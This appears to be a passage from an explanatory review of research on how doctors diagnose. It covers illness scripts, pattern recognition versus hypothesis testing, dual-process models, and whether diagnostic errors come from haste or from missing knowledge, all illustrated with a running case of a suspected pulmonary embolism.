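Doctors and students both read typical cases faster, as the theory predicts. Custers and colleagues had also expected doctors to read the background itself faster when it was typical, but this barely happened in either group. Instead, doctors read typical symptoms especially quickly after a typical background, while students did not, though this difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. A doctor who relied on averages might also read expected findings faster, so the experiment supports stored expectations in general more than it supports scripts.

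The order of the findings is a better test. Custers's 2015 review reports that presenting information in random order harms experts' performance much more than novices', sometimes enough to remove the experts' advantage. This result favours scripts over simple averages.

Evidence also suggests that experience adds enabling conditions to a script. The 1996 paper describes an earlier study in which doctors diagnosed patients from the complaint alone or from the complaint with background information. The background improved accuracy by about 37% among newly qualified doctors and about 75% among experienced family doctors. *The role of illness scripts in the development of medical diagnostic expertise* (Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt, 1998) reports that people who had seen more patients with a disease listed more of its enabling conditions. Both doctors in the woman's case might know that sitting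 still can cause clots, but the one who has seen it happen is more likely to think of embolism on hearing about the coach.

Default values can distort memory. Custers cites experiments in which people remembered typical symptoms that the case description had never mentioned. In another study, pediatricians asked about former patients filled gaps in their memory with typical features of the disease. A doctor who has settled on pneumonia could similarly tell a colleague that the woman was coughing up phlegm when she had only a dry cough.

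Custers also argues for revising the 1990 account of how scripts develop, in which students begin with the mechanisms of disease and condense them into scripts as they gain experience. People with no medical training already have script-like knowledge of common diseases, and a public campaign on how to spot a stroke can give them a simple script with almost no biology in it. Custers therefore thinks students acquire many rough scripts early, and that practice then adjusts them to the limited information available at the start of a visit. Seeing many patients with different diseases should help with that adjustment more than a long discussion of one fascinating case.

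### Do experts reason forward?

Recognition seems to run from the findings to the diagnosis, which researchers call forward reasoning. A doctor reasoning forward might think, "She sat still for nine hours and her calf is sore, so she may have a clot." A doctor reasoning backward starts with the hypothesis and might think, "If she has a clot, her calf may be sore, so I should ask."

The best-known evidence comes from Patel and Groen's *Knowledge based solution strategies in medical reasoning* (1986). They gave seven cardiologists a written case of acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, and asked them to diagnose it and explain the underlying disease process. Among those who got the diagnosis right, the explanations fitted a model of pure forward reasoning, from the findings in the text to the diagnosis. Those who got it wrong tended to mix this with backward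 reasoning, starting from a general hypothesis and working back to the text.

Seven cardiologists working on one case are a small basis for a theory of expertise, and the method may have produced part of the result. The cardiologists were given all the facts in writing, which removed much of the need to reason backward from a hypothesis. In a real visit, a doctor has to choose what to ask, and needs a hypothesis to choose well. Doctors who start with only the complaint diagnose less accurately, mainly because they fail to collect critical information.

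The cardiologists were also explaining a case after reading it. Someone who already knows the answer can easily arrange the findings so that they lead to it. Norman thinks forward reasoning is probably a by-product of knowing the answer, since it is unclear whether it leads to a successful diagnosis or results from one.

Patel, Arocha and Groen studied how cardiologists, psychiatrists and surgeons explained cases from inside and outside their own fields. The specialists tended to reason forward about the parts they knew, and either ignored the unfamiliar parts or explained them by reasoning backward. A written format alone would not cause that difference, but the specialists may have reasoned forward about the familiar parts because they had already solved them.

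An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning the direction of reasoning. In *The Benefit of Diagnostic Hypotheses in Clinical Reasoning*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1999) taught psychology undergraduates to read electrocardiograms. The forward group listed all the features, then applied rules to reach a diagnosis. The backward group tried to work out the diagnosis, then looked for features that supported it. The forward group was right 41.9% of the time and the backward group 61.3%. Because the forward group had lost access to the tracing after listing the features, the researchers repeated the experiment and let that group keep it. The gap narrowed to 49.4% against 61.9% but was still statistically significant.

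These beginners were laboriously collecting features, unlike a cardiologist recognising endocarditis. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to teach students to reason forward to make them more like experts. Forward reasoning is more plausibly a sign that a doctor knows the disease well.

### Does recognition make doctors more accurate?

Norman raises the same doubt about *Diagnostic reasoning strategies and diagnostic success* (Coderre, Mandin and colleagues, 2003), in which correct diagnoses were more strongly associated with pattern recognition than with hypothesis testing. The researchers recorded experts and non-experts thinking aloud about patients with four kinds of digestive complaint. They classified the reasoning as hypothesis testing, pattern recognition or scheme-inductive reasoning, in which the doctor works through a decision tree that starts with the complaint. A tree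 for breathlessness, for example, might first separate heart problems from lung problems.

According to Norman, pattern recognition had a tenfold advantage over hypothesis testing, and decision trees had a fivefold advantage. Coderre and colleagues compared odds, which makes the advantages sound larger than they are. If hypothesis testing led to the right diagnosis half the time, its odds of success would be 1 to 1. The odds for pattern recognition would then be 10 to 1, or a 91% success rate, and the odds for decision trees would be 5 to 1, or 83%.

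A bigger problem is that doctors tend to recognise the diseases they know well. In an invented example, doctors are right in 90% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones, whichever strategy they use. If they mostly use recognition for the familiar cases and hypothesis testing for the others, recognition will appear more accurate even though the strategy makes no difference.

| | Recognition: correct diagnoses | Hypothesis testing: correct diagnoses |
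|---|---|---|
| 100 familiar cases | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 |
| 100 unfamiliar cases | 3 of 10 | 27 of 90 |
| All cases | 84 of 100 | 36 of 100 |

The odds of success are 84 to 16 with recognition and 36 to 64 with hypothesis testing, which gives an odds ratio of more than nine. Almost all of a tenfold advantage in odds could therefore appear even if recognition helped no one.

Coderre and colleagues did find that strategy predicted success separately from expertise and the type of complaint. But an expert in digestive disease still knows some causes of a complaint better than others, and that difference would remain even after accounting for both. *The effect of question format and task difficulty on reasoning strategies* (Heemskerk, Norman and colleagues, 2008), a study of 13 residents, adds to the doubt because it found that task difficulty and question format both affected which strategy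 the residents used.

Researchers may also have misclassified some of the reasoning. Eva points out that people often do not know what led them to a decision, so doctors cannot reliably report whether they used pattern recognition. Asking them to think aloud has a similar weakness. A doctor who recognises pneumonia at once has little to report, and if she talks through the evidence to be helpful, the transcript may look like hypothesis testing.

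This objection is serious for studies that count how often doctors use each strategy. It is much weaker against the experiments by Brooks and Hatala, who changed which cases the doctors had seen and measured the effect on their diagnoses, so the doctors didn't have to explain their reasoning. Norman and Brooks offer another sign that experts rely on something they cannot easily state. Dermatologists predicted only 11% to 60% of their colleagues' errors, which would be surprising if they all applied the same known rules.

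To test whether pattern recognition improves accuracy, researchers have to assign some people to use it. Norman describes an experiment in which medical students learned to diagnose skin diseases and then took a test. Some were told to use pattern recognition, and others to identify the features carefully before deciding. The two groups were equally accurate. The instructions may not have fully controlled how the students thought, but the result does not support the idea that choosing recognition brings a tenfold benefit.

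### Can beginners use it?

Coderre and colleagues also noted a common warning that medical students have too little experience to rely on pattern recognition, with "potentially grim consequences" for patients. Eva rejects this warning because even the most junior students form hypotheses quickly, presumably in part from earlier experience, and because a supervising doctor is normally responsible for the patient's care. The second argument depends on how closely the supervisor checks, and it is weaker for a newly qualified doctor alone on a night shift.

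Experiments suggest that beginners can benefit from recognition very early. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman tested 12 students who had not yet begun clinical training and found that they did better when they relied on similarity to earlier cases, especially on atypical cases. Residents, by contrast, improved when they used an analytic strategy. In a memory experiment by Custers (2018), even students with little experience of the diseases appeared to organise their knowledge in illness scripts.

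Building up enough cases takes years. Norman cites an estimate that a chess master remembers 50,000 positions. After seeing one embolism, a student may recognise a second that looks much the same but miss the woman's, which looks like pneumonia. Teachers may be able to speed up this learning by choosing the examples. *Practice Makes Perfect*, by Hatala, Brooks and Norman, compared students who practised on electrocardiograms with the diagnoses mixed together to students who practised one diagnosis at a time. Norman cites this work as early evidence that a better sequence of cases can greatly improve learning. A student who sees pneumonia and embolism side by side may learn to tell them apart.

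### When recognition supplies a plan

Doctors can also use recognition to decide what to do. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the recognition-primed decision model, which researchers have applied to fire commanders, trauma nurses and others who must act quickly on incomplete information. In this model, experienced people recognise a situation and think of a course of action without listing and comparing options. They then imagine carrying it out, and go ahead unless they foresee a problem, in which case they move on to another plan.

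The emergency doctor might recognise pneumonia and think of sending the woman home with antibiotics. The doctor then imagines the next two days and realises that, with her oxygen level already low, she could get worse overnight. The doctor rejects that plan and considers keeping her in hospital. If that seems good enough, the doctor considers no other options.

The model has two variations for harder situations. In the first, the doctor is unsure what is happening and has to make sense of it before a familiar plan applies. For instance, pneumonia does not explain a sore calf, and a doctor who tries to imagine how it could might think of a clot instead. In the second, the doctor knows the diagnosis but not how to respond. If the scan had shown a clot in a woman who had just had an operation, the doctor might imagine one treatment after another until one seemed safe.

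Medical researchers have studied how recognition guides treatment much less than how it guides diagnosis. In 2005 Norman wrote that little was known about what influences doctors' treatment decisions. More recent notes to Bowen's article extend the illness script to a "management script", a stored set of actions a doctor can take for a particular problem, and suggest that the doctor's summary of the patient may bring this script to mind.

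In Klein's model, the doctor takes the first acceptable plan, whereas Pauker and Kassirer's threshold requires the doctor to weigh the benefit of treatment against its harm. Klein's approach is faster, but the doctor may miss a better plan. Checking a plan by imagining it also depends on the diagnosis being right. A doctor who is sure the woman has pneumonia will imagine pneumonia responding to antibiotics. This may reveal that she is too ill to go home, but if she has a clot, it could still go untreated overnight in hospital.

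## Whether the two models compete: dual-process and combined accounts

A doctor who gives the woman antibiotics may have recognised pneumonia, tested it as a guess, or done some of each. Researchers largely agree that doctors use both recognition and testing, but not on how the two fit together. Doctors might reach any given diagnosis by one or the other. They might rely on recognition for familiar cases and testing for strange ones. Or they might use both in a single process, first recognising possible diagnoses and then testing them.

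### What each possibility means for the woman

If recognition and hypothesis testing compete, a doctor who uses one gains nothing from the other. Remembering a similar patient, for example, would not help a doctor who is testing hypotheses. Advising doctors to use both should then work no better than advising them to use whichever works best.

If doctors use one model for easy cases and the other for hard ones, their choice depends on whether a case seems familiar. This patient's case seems familiar because she has a fever, a cough and a shadow on her X-ray. The doctor would treat her for pneumonia without testing any hypotheses, unless something odd, such as her sore calf, came up by chance. A dangerous disease that looks ordinary would therefore get the least scrutiny.

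If the two models describe stages of one process, the doctor does some testing no matter how familiar the patient's case seems, but tests only the hypotheses that came to mind. If embolism was not one of them, the doctor has no reason to ask about her legs.

Doctors may use quick recognition for familiar cases and slower reasoning for unfamiliar ones, or they may use both in stages, guessing first and then checking. To tell which, a researcher can look at whether doctors make quick guesses in unfamiliar cases and do some checking in familiar ones. Both should happen if doctors work in stages, and neither should if they use a different process for each kind of case.

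The evidence on how cases begin favours the view that doctors reason in stages. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which emergency physicians formed most of their hypotheses without conscious effort, either before they began evaluating the patient or within the first five minutes. *An analysis of clinical reasoning through a recent and comprehensive approach* (Pelaccia, Tardif and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar pattern in general practitioners, who quickly framed the problem from its most striking features and then deliberately collected information until they could decide.

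Pelaccia and colleagues also cite a finding from Neufeld's group, similar to that of Barrows and colleagues, that people who had not considered the right diagnosis in the first five minutes had a 95% chance of being wrong. This would be expected if people can only test diagnoses that recognition has brought to mind. But easy cases would produce a similar pattern on their own, because they make both early guesses and final answers more likely to be right.

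According to preliminary findings in the same 2011 paper, doctors rely more on analysis when they have time, when the stakes are high, or when the problem is complex or ambiguous. Most plausibly, recognition usually comes first and difficulty affects how much testing follows.

The difference affects which AI-generated cues are useful. An early suggestion of embolism would suit a doctor who works in stages, but a doctor who tests only when a case seems strange might benefit more from a note that pneumonia does not explain a sore calf.

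### Croskerry's universal model

Most current attempts to combine the two models use dual-process theory, which comes from cognitive psychology. It divides thinking into a fast, intuitive mode, called System 1, and a slow, analytical mode, called System 2. The best-known medical version is by Pat Croskerry, a professor of emergency medicine at Dalhousie University in Canada. Croskerry (2009), in *A Universal Model of Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the path to a diagnosis in five steps:

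1. The patient's symptoms and signs reach the doctor, either directly or through someone else, such as a junior colleague.
2. The doctor either recognises the presentation or does not.
3. If the doctor recognises it, System 1 responds at once. If the presentation is unfamiliar or ambiguous, System 2 works through the possibilities. A headache across the whole head, for example, could come from muscle tension, migraine, meningitis or bleeding around the brain.
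4. Either system may override the other.
5. The output of one or both systems goes through a final adjustment, which Croskerry calls calibration, and the result is the diagnosis.

Croskerry uses the term "rational override" for System 2 overriding System 1, and gives the example of a rash that looks like shingles at first glance. Shingles normally stays on one side of the body, so a rash that crosses the midline should make the doctor reconsider. In the woman's case, the calf could do the same. Croskerry notes that an override takes effort and is less likely when a doctor is tired or distracted.

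Intuition can also override analysis. A doctor may have learned a decision rule for estimating the chance of a pulmonary embolism before any test, and agree that it is the best approach, but then ignore it with a particular patient and follow a feeling. Croskerry calls this a "dysrationalia" override, from a psychologist's term for irrational thinking in intelligent people. Croskerry considers following the feeling a poor general strategy, but allows that it is sometimes right because a doctor may notice something about the patient that the rule leaves out.

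The model also includes learning. A student who sees a shingles rash for the first time doesn't recognise it and has to use System 2 to work out what it is. After enough cases, the student recognises the rash without effort, using System 1.

The second and third steps divide the work by difficulty, but the overrides let a doctor recognise first and test afterwards, as in the stages account. This flexibility makes the model useful for teaching. It also makes the model hard to refute, because some combination of recognition, override and calibration will describe whatever a doctor does, and because Croskerry does not specify when an override will occur or how calibration combines two conflicting answers. He presents the model as a basic framework and warns that not all medical reasoning falls neatly into one system or the other.

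### Why the two models do not match the two systems

Croskerry and many other writers class pattern recognition as an intuitive approach and hypothetico-deductive reasoning as an analytical one. Corrao and Argano (2022), in *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning*, describe fast thinking as relying on pattern recognition and slow thinking as analytical and "hypothetical-deductive". *Which Clinical Reasoning Models Are Used by Physiotherapists, Occupational Therapists*, a review of the allied health professions, found the same pairing in research on physiotherapy.

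The pairing leaves out the first half of the hypothetico-deductive model, forming hypotheses, which is usually quick and effortless. Pelaccia and colleagues accepted the pairing in 2011, but they described hypothesis testing in the same paper as a way to check ideas that intuition had already produced.

Testing can be intuitive too. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry*, a review, explains that fast thinking can follow rules if long practice has made them automatic. An emergency doctor who has asked hundreds of breathless patients about their legs may ask the woman without thinking of a clot. The question still tests for embolism, and her answer can change the diagnosis.

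Slow thinking is not always hypothesis testing. A student who lists every finding and applies rules to reach a diagnosis is reasoning analytically, but has no hypothesis to test until the end. A doctor can also rely on resemblance deliberately, by trying to recall a similar patient.

Pelaccia later took a different position. In 2019, Pelaccia, Forestier and Wemmert, in *Deconstructing the diagnostic reasoning of human versus artificial intelligence*, compared doctors with AI systems. HealthExec's *3 key differences between the diagnostic reasoning of humans and AI* quotes them as writing that doctors mainly use a hypothetico-deductive approach, and that the mental processes behind it "can be either intuitive or analytical". This is the better view. The hypothetico-deductive model describes the order in which a doctor works, while dual-process theory describes how the doctor carries out each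 step. All four combinations could occur in the woman's visit:

| | Intuitive | Analytical |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a hypothesis | Pneumonia comes to mind as she describes the pain | The doctor goes through the parts of the chest that can hurt and arrives at the arteries of the lung |
| Testing it | The doctor asks about her legs out of habit | The doctor estimates the chance of a clot and works out whether a D-dimer result could change the plan |

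By 2024, Pelaccia was arguing explicitly that the two systems work in stages. In *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024) contrast two readings of dual-process theory. In the one they consider dominant in emergency medicine, the systems often work against each other, with System 1 making mistakes and System 2 correcting them. In the one they prefer, System 1 always starts, even in beginners. Beginners' first ideas are vaguer and more often wrong, so beginners depend heavily on rules and procedures. As doctors gain experience, System 2 more often just confirms the diagnosis.

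In a companion paper, *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, the same four researchers (Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, 2024) go further and argue that both modes result from what the doctor retrieves from memory, rather than being independent processes. A doctor who remembers an embolism much like the woman's has an answer immediately, while one who remembers only a lecture on clotting has to work towards it. If they are right, asking what a doctor knew is more informative than asking which system the doctor used.

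### Experiments with novices who used both

The best experimental evidence on combining the two comes from McMaster University. Ark's (2005) master's thesis, *The pedagogical value of adopting multifaceted approaches to diagnostic reasoning*, reports an experiment, run with Lee Brooks and Kevin Eva, on 48 psychology undergraduates who had never read an electrocardiogram. An experimenter taught each student ten diagnostic categories, including normal, using a list of key features and four example tracings per category. The students then practised on ten tracings and took a test on twenty, half of which they had seen in training.

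The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups of twelve, which differed only in their instructions. The first group diagnosed by resemblance to earlier tracings and trusted the sense of familiarity. The second marked every feature it could see on a checklist before choosing a diagnosis. The third did the same after a hint that the practice tracings came from the training book. The fourth received both instructions openly, with a warning not to "jump the gun". Afterwards, the first group went through the tracings again, marked the features and revised its answers if necessary.

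| Instructions | Correct on tracings seen in training | Correct on new tracings | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance only | 48.3% | 34.2% | 41.3% |
| Features first | 48.3% | 35.8% | 42.1% |
| Resemblance, then features on a second look | 58.3% | 42.5% | 50.4% |
| Features first, with a hint about resemblance | 64.2% | 42.5% | 53.3% |
| Both, stated openly | 67.5% | 45.0% | 56.3% |

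Neither strategy was better, but the students who used both did clearly better than those who used only one. There would be no reason to expect this if recognition and testing competed. The advantage also appeared on new tracings, so the students weren't simply remembering the answers.

The features that students marked suggest why. On the average tracing, the features-first group marked 2.21 features that were not there, compared with 0.87 in the group that received both instructions. The two groups found about the same number of features that pointed to the correct diagnosis. Students with a diagnosis in mind apparently knew what to look for, while those without one were left with a long list of features that fitted no diagnosis. This also helps explain why students who started from a diagnosis did better in the earlier experiment than those who started from the features. Ark notes that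 the more successful students in that experiment had in effect received a combined instruction.

The single-strategy instructions might instead have kept students from reasoning as they normally would. Ark tested this with another 48 undergraduates, eight diagnostic categories and a comparison group that used whatever strategy came naturally. Students given the combined instruction were right 71% of the time, compared with 61% for the comparison group, and the difference was about the same a week later. Half of each group had also learned by comparing easily confused diagnoses side by side. Students who had both this training and the combined instruction were right 78% of the time, compared with 57% for those who had neither.

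Both experiments used small groups, and Ark's statistical test treated the answers almost as if each came from a different person, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The students who revised their first impressions looked at every tracing twice, so extra time may explain part of their improvement. Time alone is a doubtful explanation, though, because telling doctors to slow down has generally not made them more accurate.

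The results also complicate the claim that knowledge alone explains diagnostic accuracy. Students in the first experiment had the same training, yet changing the instructions raised their accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points. Norman and colleagues could reply that the instructions helped students retrieve more of what they had learned. That seems plausible, but how people approach a case would still affect which knowledge they use.

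### What this implies about experts

Pelaccia and colleagues wrote in 2011 that combining the strategies helps expert physicians as well as novices. Ark's study cannot show that it helps experts, because the participants were students. Those who used both strategies were about as accurate as second-year residents, but the task was narrow, with a short list of diagnoses and all the evidence on one sheet of paper.

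Experts may gain less from being told to combine the strategies because they already do. Ark suggests this is why residents in the earlier skin-disease experiments responded when told to study the features but not when told to rely on resemblance, which they found hard to avoid anyway. Residents also did better on typical cases, which Ark takes as a sign of analysis. That is weaker evidence, because a doctor might also recognise a typical case by its resemblance to the average patient with the disease.

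ICE Blog's *#KeyLIMEPodcast 338* summarises a more direct comparison, in which researchers tracked the eye movements of ten medical students, ten emergency residents and ten senior emergency physicians as they read electrocardiograms, and then interviewed them. Everyone used both modes. The senior physicians often recognised the diagnosis within seconds, and turned to analysis when they saw no abnormality at first or wanted to double-check particular features. The double-checking fits the stages account, while the switch to analysis when recognition failed fits a division of labour. The study relied partly on the physicians' own explanations, and it did not test whether checking improved their accuracy. Using both modes is sensible advice for a practising doctor, but the evidence for it comes mostly from experiments with beginners.

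### Reasoning spread over a team, its records and its setting

All these accounts place the reasoning in one doctor's head. Researchers who study situated cognition object that thinking depends on its setting. Those who study distributed cognition add that people often share thinking with colleagues and tools such as records and screens. During the woman's visit, a nurse takes the first history, the laboratory measures the D-dimer and a radiologist reads the scan. If the nurse has written "chest infection?" in the record, the doctor's first impression comes partly from the nurse.

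Some evidence supports this view. In *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 physicians and interviewed doctors about their cases. They found that much of the reasoning extended over several visits, as doctors reinterpreted earlier findings, and that notes recorded only part of it. *Collaborative clinical reasoning*, a review by Lee, Lai and colleagues (2024), includes a study of informal conversations in a medical team. Team members interpreted findings together, as well as proposing and checking hypotheses, and sometimes put off the diagnosis.

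However, this account is too underdeveloped to replace the two models. Lee and colleagues found only 24 relevant studies from 2011 to 2020, and only two defined collaborative reasoning. Fourteen were about meetings of specialists from different fields, and 13 of those dealt with cancer, where the team often already has a diagnosis and is choosing a treatment. A team that proposes and checks hypotheses together is also still using hypothetico-deductive reasoning, with the steps divided among its members.

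The objection is stronger against the experiments than against the models. Ark's students had all the evidence in front of them and nobody else's opinion to consider. In a hospital, the first doctor might write "pneumonia" in the notes, leave out the worry about the patient's calf, and go off shift before the scan. The next doctor, or an AI program that had only the notes, would then start from a diagnosis that looked more certain than it was.

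## What causes diagnostic errors: hasty thinking or missing knowledge

Suppose the emergency doctor had sent the woman home with antibiotics instead of ordering the scan, and she had come back two days later, much sicker, with an obvious clot. One colleague reviewing the case might think the doctor settled on pneumonia too quickly. Another might think the doctor did not know that a clot can cause a fever and a shadow on an X-ray. How the hospital tried to prevent the next error would depend on which colleague it believed.

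The more popular explanation is haste. It relies on two terms from psychology. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as judging a disease likely because it comes easily to mind, and a cognitive bias is a systematic error that such a shortcut can produce. Norman and Eva (2010), in *Diagnostic error and clinical reasoning*, summarise the consensus of the literature on diagnostic error, which amounts to the first three steps of this argument:

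1. Most diagnostic errors are cognitive, meaning that they come from the doctor's thinking.
2. Most cognitive errors are the result of biases.
3. Biases come from fast, intuitive thinking (System 1).
4. Doctors who slow down and think analytically will therefore make fewer errors.

*10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* (Le, Deng and Le, 2026) repeats the view that diagnostic errors typically come from flawed reasoning rather than a lack of theoretical knowledge.

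### How many errors involve the doctor's thinking

The best-known evidence is *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), by Graber, Franklin and Gordon. They collected 100 diagnostic errors involving internists (specialists in adult medicine) from voluntary reports, hospital quality checks, and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety patients were injured, 33 of them fatally. The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed everything that contributed to each error.

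The researchers found cognitive factors in 74% of the 100 cases and system-related factors, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, in 65%. They found no fault of either kind in seven cases. The other 93 had 548 contributing factors, or about six each. These totals imply that 46 cases involved both kinds of factor and 28 involved only cognitive factors.

Most of these errors had a cognitive cause, but far fewer had only cognitive causes. If the laboratory had been slow to report the woman's D-dimer and the doctor had not waited for it, her case would have counted under both headings. The sample also included only errors that someone had noticed and reported, and these may differ from errors that went unnoticed.

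### Telling a bias from a gap in knowledge

Graber and colleagues found that the most common single cause was premature closure, in which a doctor reaches a diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives. They rarely blamed a lack of knowledge. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) puts the share attributed to missing knowledge at around 3%, which looks like strong support for the popular argument.

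But premature closure describes what a doctor did without explaining why. Mamede and colleagues illustrate this with one of the 100 cases. A doctor diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a patient with a high white-cell count. The count was stable, and the patient actually had myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disease. The reviewers classified the error as giving too much weight to a finding. But a doctor who did not know that the syndrome could look like this would have made the same mistake because of missing knowledge.

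Reviewers also know how the case ended, which can cause hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017), 37 physicians read eight cases and picked out the biases in each from a list. The ending implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong.

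The physicians did not agree on which biases were present, either. Their agreement on individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Agreement may have been low partly because the researchers had not written the cases to illustrate any particular bias. Physicians might agree more about an obvious example.

Zwaan and colleagues therefore give good reason to distrust the labels that reviewers attach to past errors, including those in the 2005 study, but they do not show that biases are rare. Hindsight could also distort a reviewer's judgment that a doctor lacked knowledge, since a reviewer who has seen the clot on the scan may think any competent doctor would have known to look for it.

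Some teachers still defend the emphasis on bias. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) disputes that knowledge deficits are the primary cause of diagnostic error. It says that doctors reason rapidly, rarely document the steps and may not be aware of them. This is a fair explanation of why reviewers overlook reasoning mistakes, but the same gaps make it harder to prove that a bias caused any particular error.

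### Are quick diagnoses less accurate?

*The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy* (Sherbino, Dore and colleagues, 2012) found that faster diagnoses were more often correct, which is evidence against fast thinking as the main source of error. The researchers gave 25 written cases to 75 Canadian medical graduates who had just taken a national licensing exam. The correlation between response time and accuracy was −0.54. The relationship held in 23 of the 25 cases taken individually, and overall after the researchers adjusted for the graduates' exam scores.

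A later experiment with 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States compared each resident's correct and incorrect diagnoses. Residents were faster when they were right, so the link between speed and accuracy does not arise only because better diagnosticians are quicker. Familiarity with the disease could still explain both this link and the apparent advantage of pattern recognition. If it does, forcing doctors to speed up would not improve their diagnoses.

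In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) tested whether slowing down helps. They gave 20 computer-based cases to second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools. They told 96 residents in 2010 to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and 108 residents in 2011 to be careful, thorough and reflective.

| Instruction | Average time per case | Correct diagnoses |
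|---|---|---|
| Be quick | 69 seconds | 44.5% |
| Be careful and reflective | 89 seconds | 45.0% |

The careful group spent 29% more time on each case but was barely more accurate. Because the two groups came from different years, a difference between the cohorts could have hidden a small benefit. A randomised study of 393 students, trainees and faculty doctors did not have this weakness. Some participants gave their first impression, while others were led through a directed search for the diagnosis. There was also no significant difference in accuracy between these groups.

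Extreme time pressure, however, may increase errors. Residents in Saudi Arabia made more errors when experimenters told them after every case that they were behind schedule, although the messages may have made them anxious as well as hurried. Together, these results suggest that doctors need enough time to take in a case, but that more time than that achieves little on its own.

These experiments have a limitation that favours the popular argument. They used written cases, so a hurried doctor could not miss a finding by failing to ask about it. They show that haste does little harm to how doctors interpret findings they already have, but they did not test how much it harms the search for new ones.

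### When a recent case misleads

The best experimental evidence for bias is for availability bias, which is overestimating how likely a diagnosis is because it comes easily to mind. The residents misled by a similar patient description in Hatala's electrocardiogram experiment showed this bias.

In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010) had internal medicine residents work on some cases and later diagnose others that looked similar but had different causes. When second-year residents relied on their first impressions, they made errors consistent with availability bias. The experimenters then had the residents review the findings in a structured way, which tended to counter the bias.

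This may happen even when doctors have only read about a disease. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, they diagnosed eight cases, including two that resembled the disease they had read about and two that resembled the other disease. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average accuracy was 0.56 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other.

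However, the effect is not always easy to produce. In the experiment that compared 117 residents' quick and slow diagnoses, the researchers also tried to induce availability bias, using the same method as the 2010 study. The residents named the misleading diagnosis no more often after seeing an example of it. The researchers suspected that their cases had so many possible explanations that residents were less likely to seize on one.

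The 2020 trial by Mamede and colleagues asks whether knowledge protects doctors from this bias. It had three phases, which the researchers presented to 62 residents as separate studies:

1. Each resident judged whether the suggested diagnoses for a set of cases were plausible. By random assignment, one set included hepatitis and inflammatory bowel disease, and the other included heart attack and a brain disorder caused by vitamin deficiency.
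2. Everyone diagnosed the same eight new cases. Four looked like diseases from the first set and four like diseases from the second, but all had other causes. One patient who seemed to have inflammatory bowel disease, for example, had coeliac disease.
3. The residents saw a list of findings for each of the eight diseases and had at most two seconds to decide whether each finding belonged to it. Their score on findings that distinguish look-alike diseases was the measure of knowledge.

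The researchers split the residents at the median score and counted how often each half gave the tempting wrong diagnosis. The table shows the average number of these errors in four cases.

| | Cases resembling a disease from the first phase | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Less knowledgeable residents | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| More knowledgeable residents | 0.35 | 0.52 |

The less knowledgeable half of the residents made nearly three times as many of these errors as the other half on cases that resembled a disease they had just seen. The two halves had similar amounts of clinical experience and spent almost exactly the same time on these cases, so slower thinking does not explain why the more knowledgeable half resisted the bias. Both halves spent about four seconds longer on each of these cases than on the others, which suggests that both sensed a difficulty but only residents with the right knowledge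 could resolve it.

The result is less certain than it looks in the table. Across all 62 residents, seeing a similar disease beforehand did not significantly increase errors, and the increase among the less knowledgeable half was just short of statistical significance. The experimenters also measured knowledge rather than varying it, so the more knowledgeable residents may have differed in other ways. Mamede and colleagues cite more direct evidence of cause from another of their studies, in which teaching doctors more about the diseases made them less susceptible to bias.

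### How a favoured diagnosis changes what a doctor sees

Once a wrong diagnosis comes to mind, it can affect how the doctor interprets later findings. A doctor who already favours pneumonia, for instance, may count the woman's fast pulse as more evidence for it, although the pulse also fits an embolism.

*Why do doctors make mistakes?* (Mamede, Van Gog and colleagues, 2014) found that the order of the findings in a case can greatly affect whether doctors diagnose it correctly. By Bayes's theorem, order should make no difference, because multiplying the same likelihood ratios in any order gives the same result. In the study, 72 residents diagnosed 12 cases. Some cases contained a striking finding that doctors strongly associate with one disease but that was unrelated to the patient's problem. In the complex cases, residents were right 43% of the time without this distracting finding, 36% when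 it came near the end, and 18% when it came at the beginning.

An early distraction could do this by keeping the right diagnosis from coming to mind, changing how the residents interpreted later findings, or leading them to skip those findings. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 19 residents to see whether they skipped findings. Each resident read 12 written cases, each with a suggested diagnosis presented as a colleague's opinion. Half the suggestions were right and half were plausible but wrong. Every case included findings that favoured the right diagnosis and findings that favoured the wrong one.

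Residents correctly diagnosed 57% of cases when given a correct suggestion and 20% when given an incorrect one. For a patient with viral pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, accuracy was 80% with the correct suggestion and 44% when the suggestion was pulmonary embolism. No one diagnosed the cases without a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from correct suggestions helping and how much from incorrect ones misleading.

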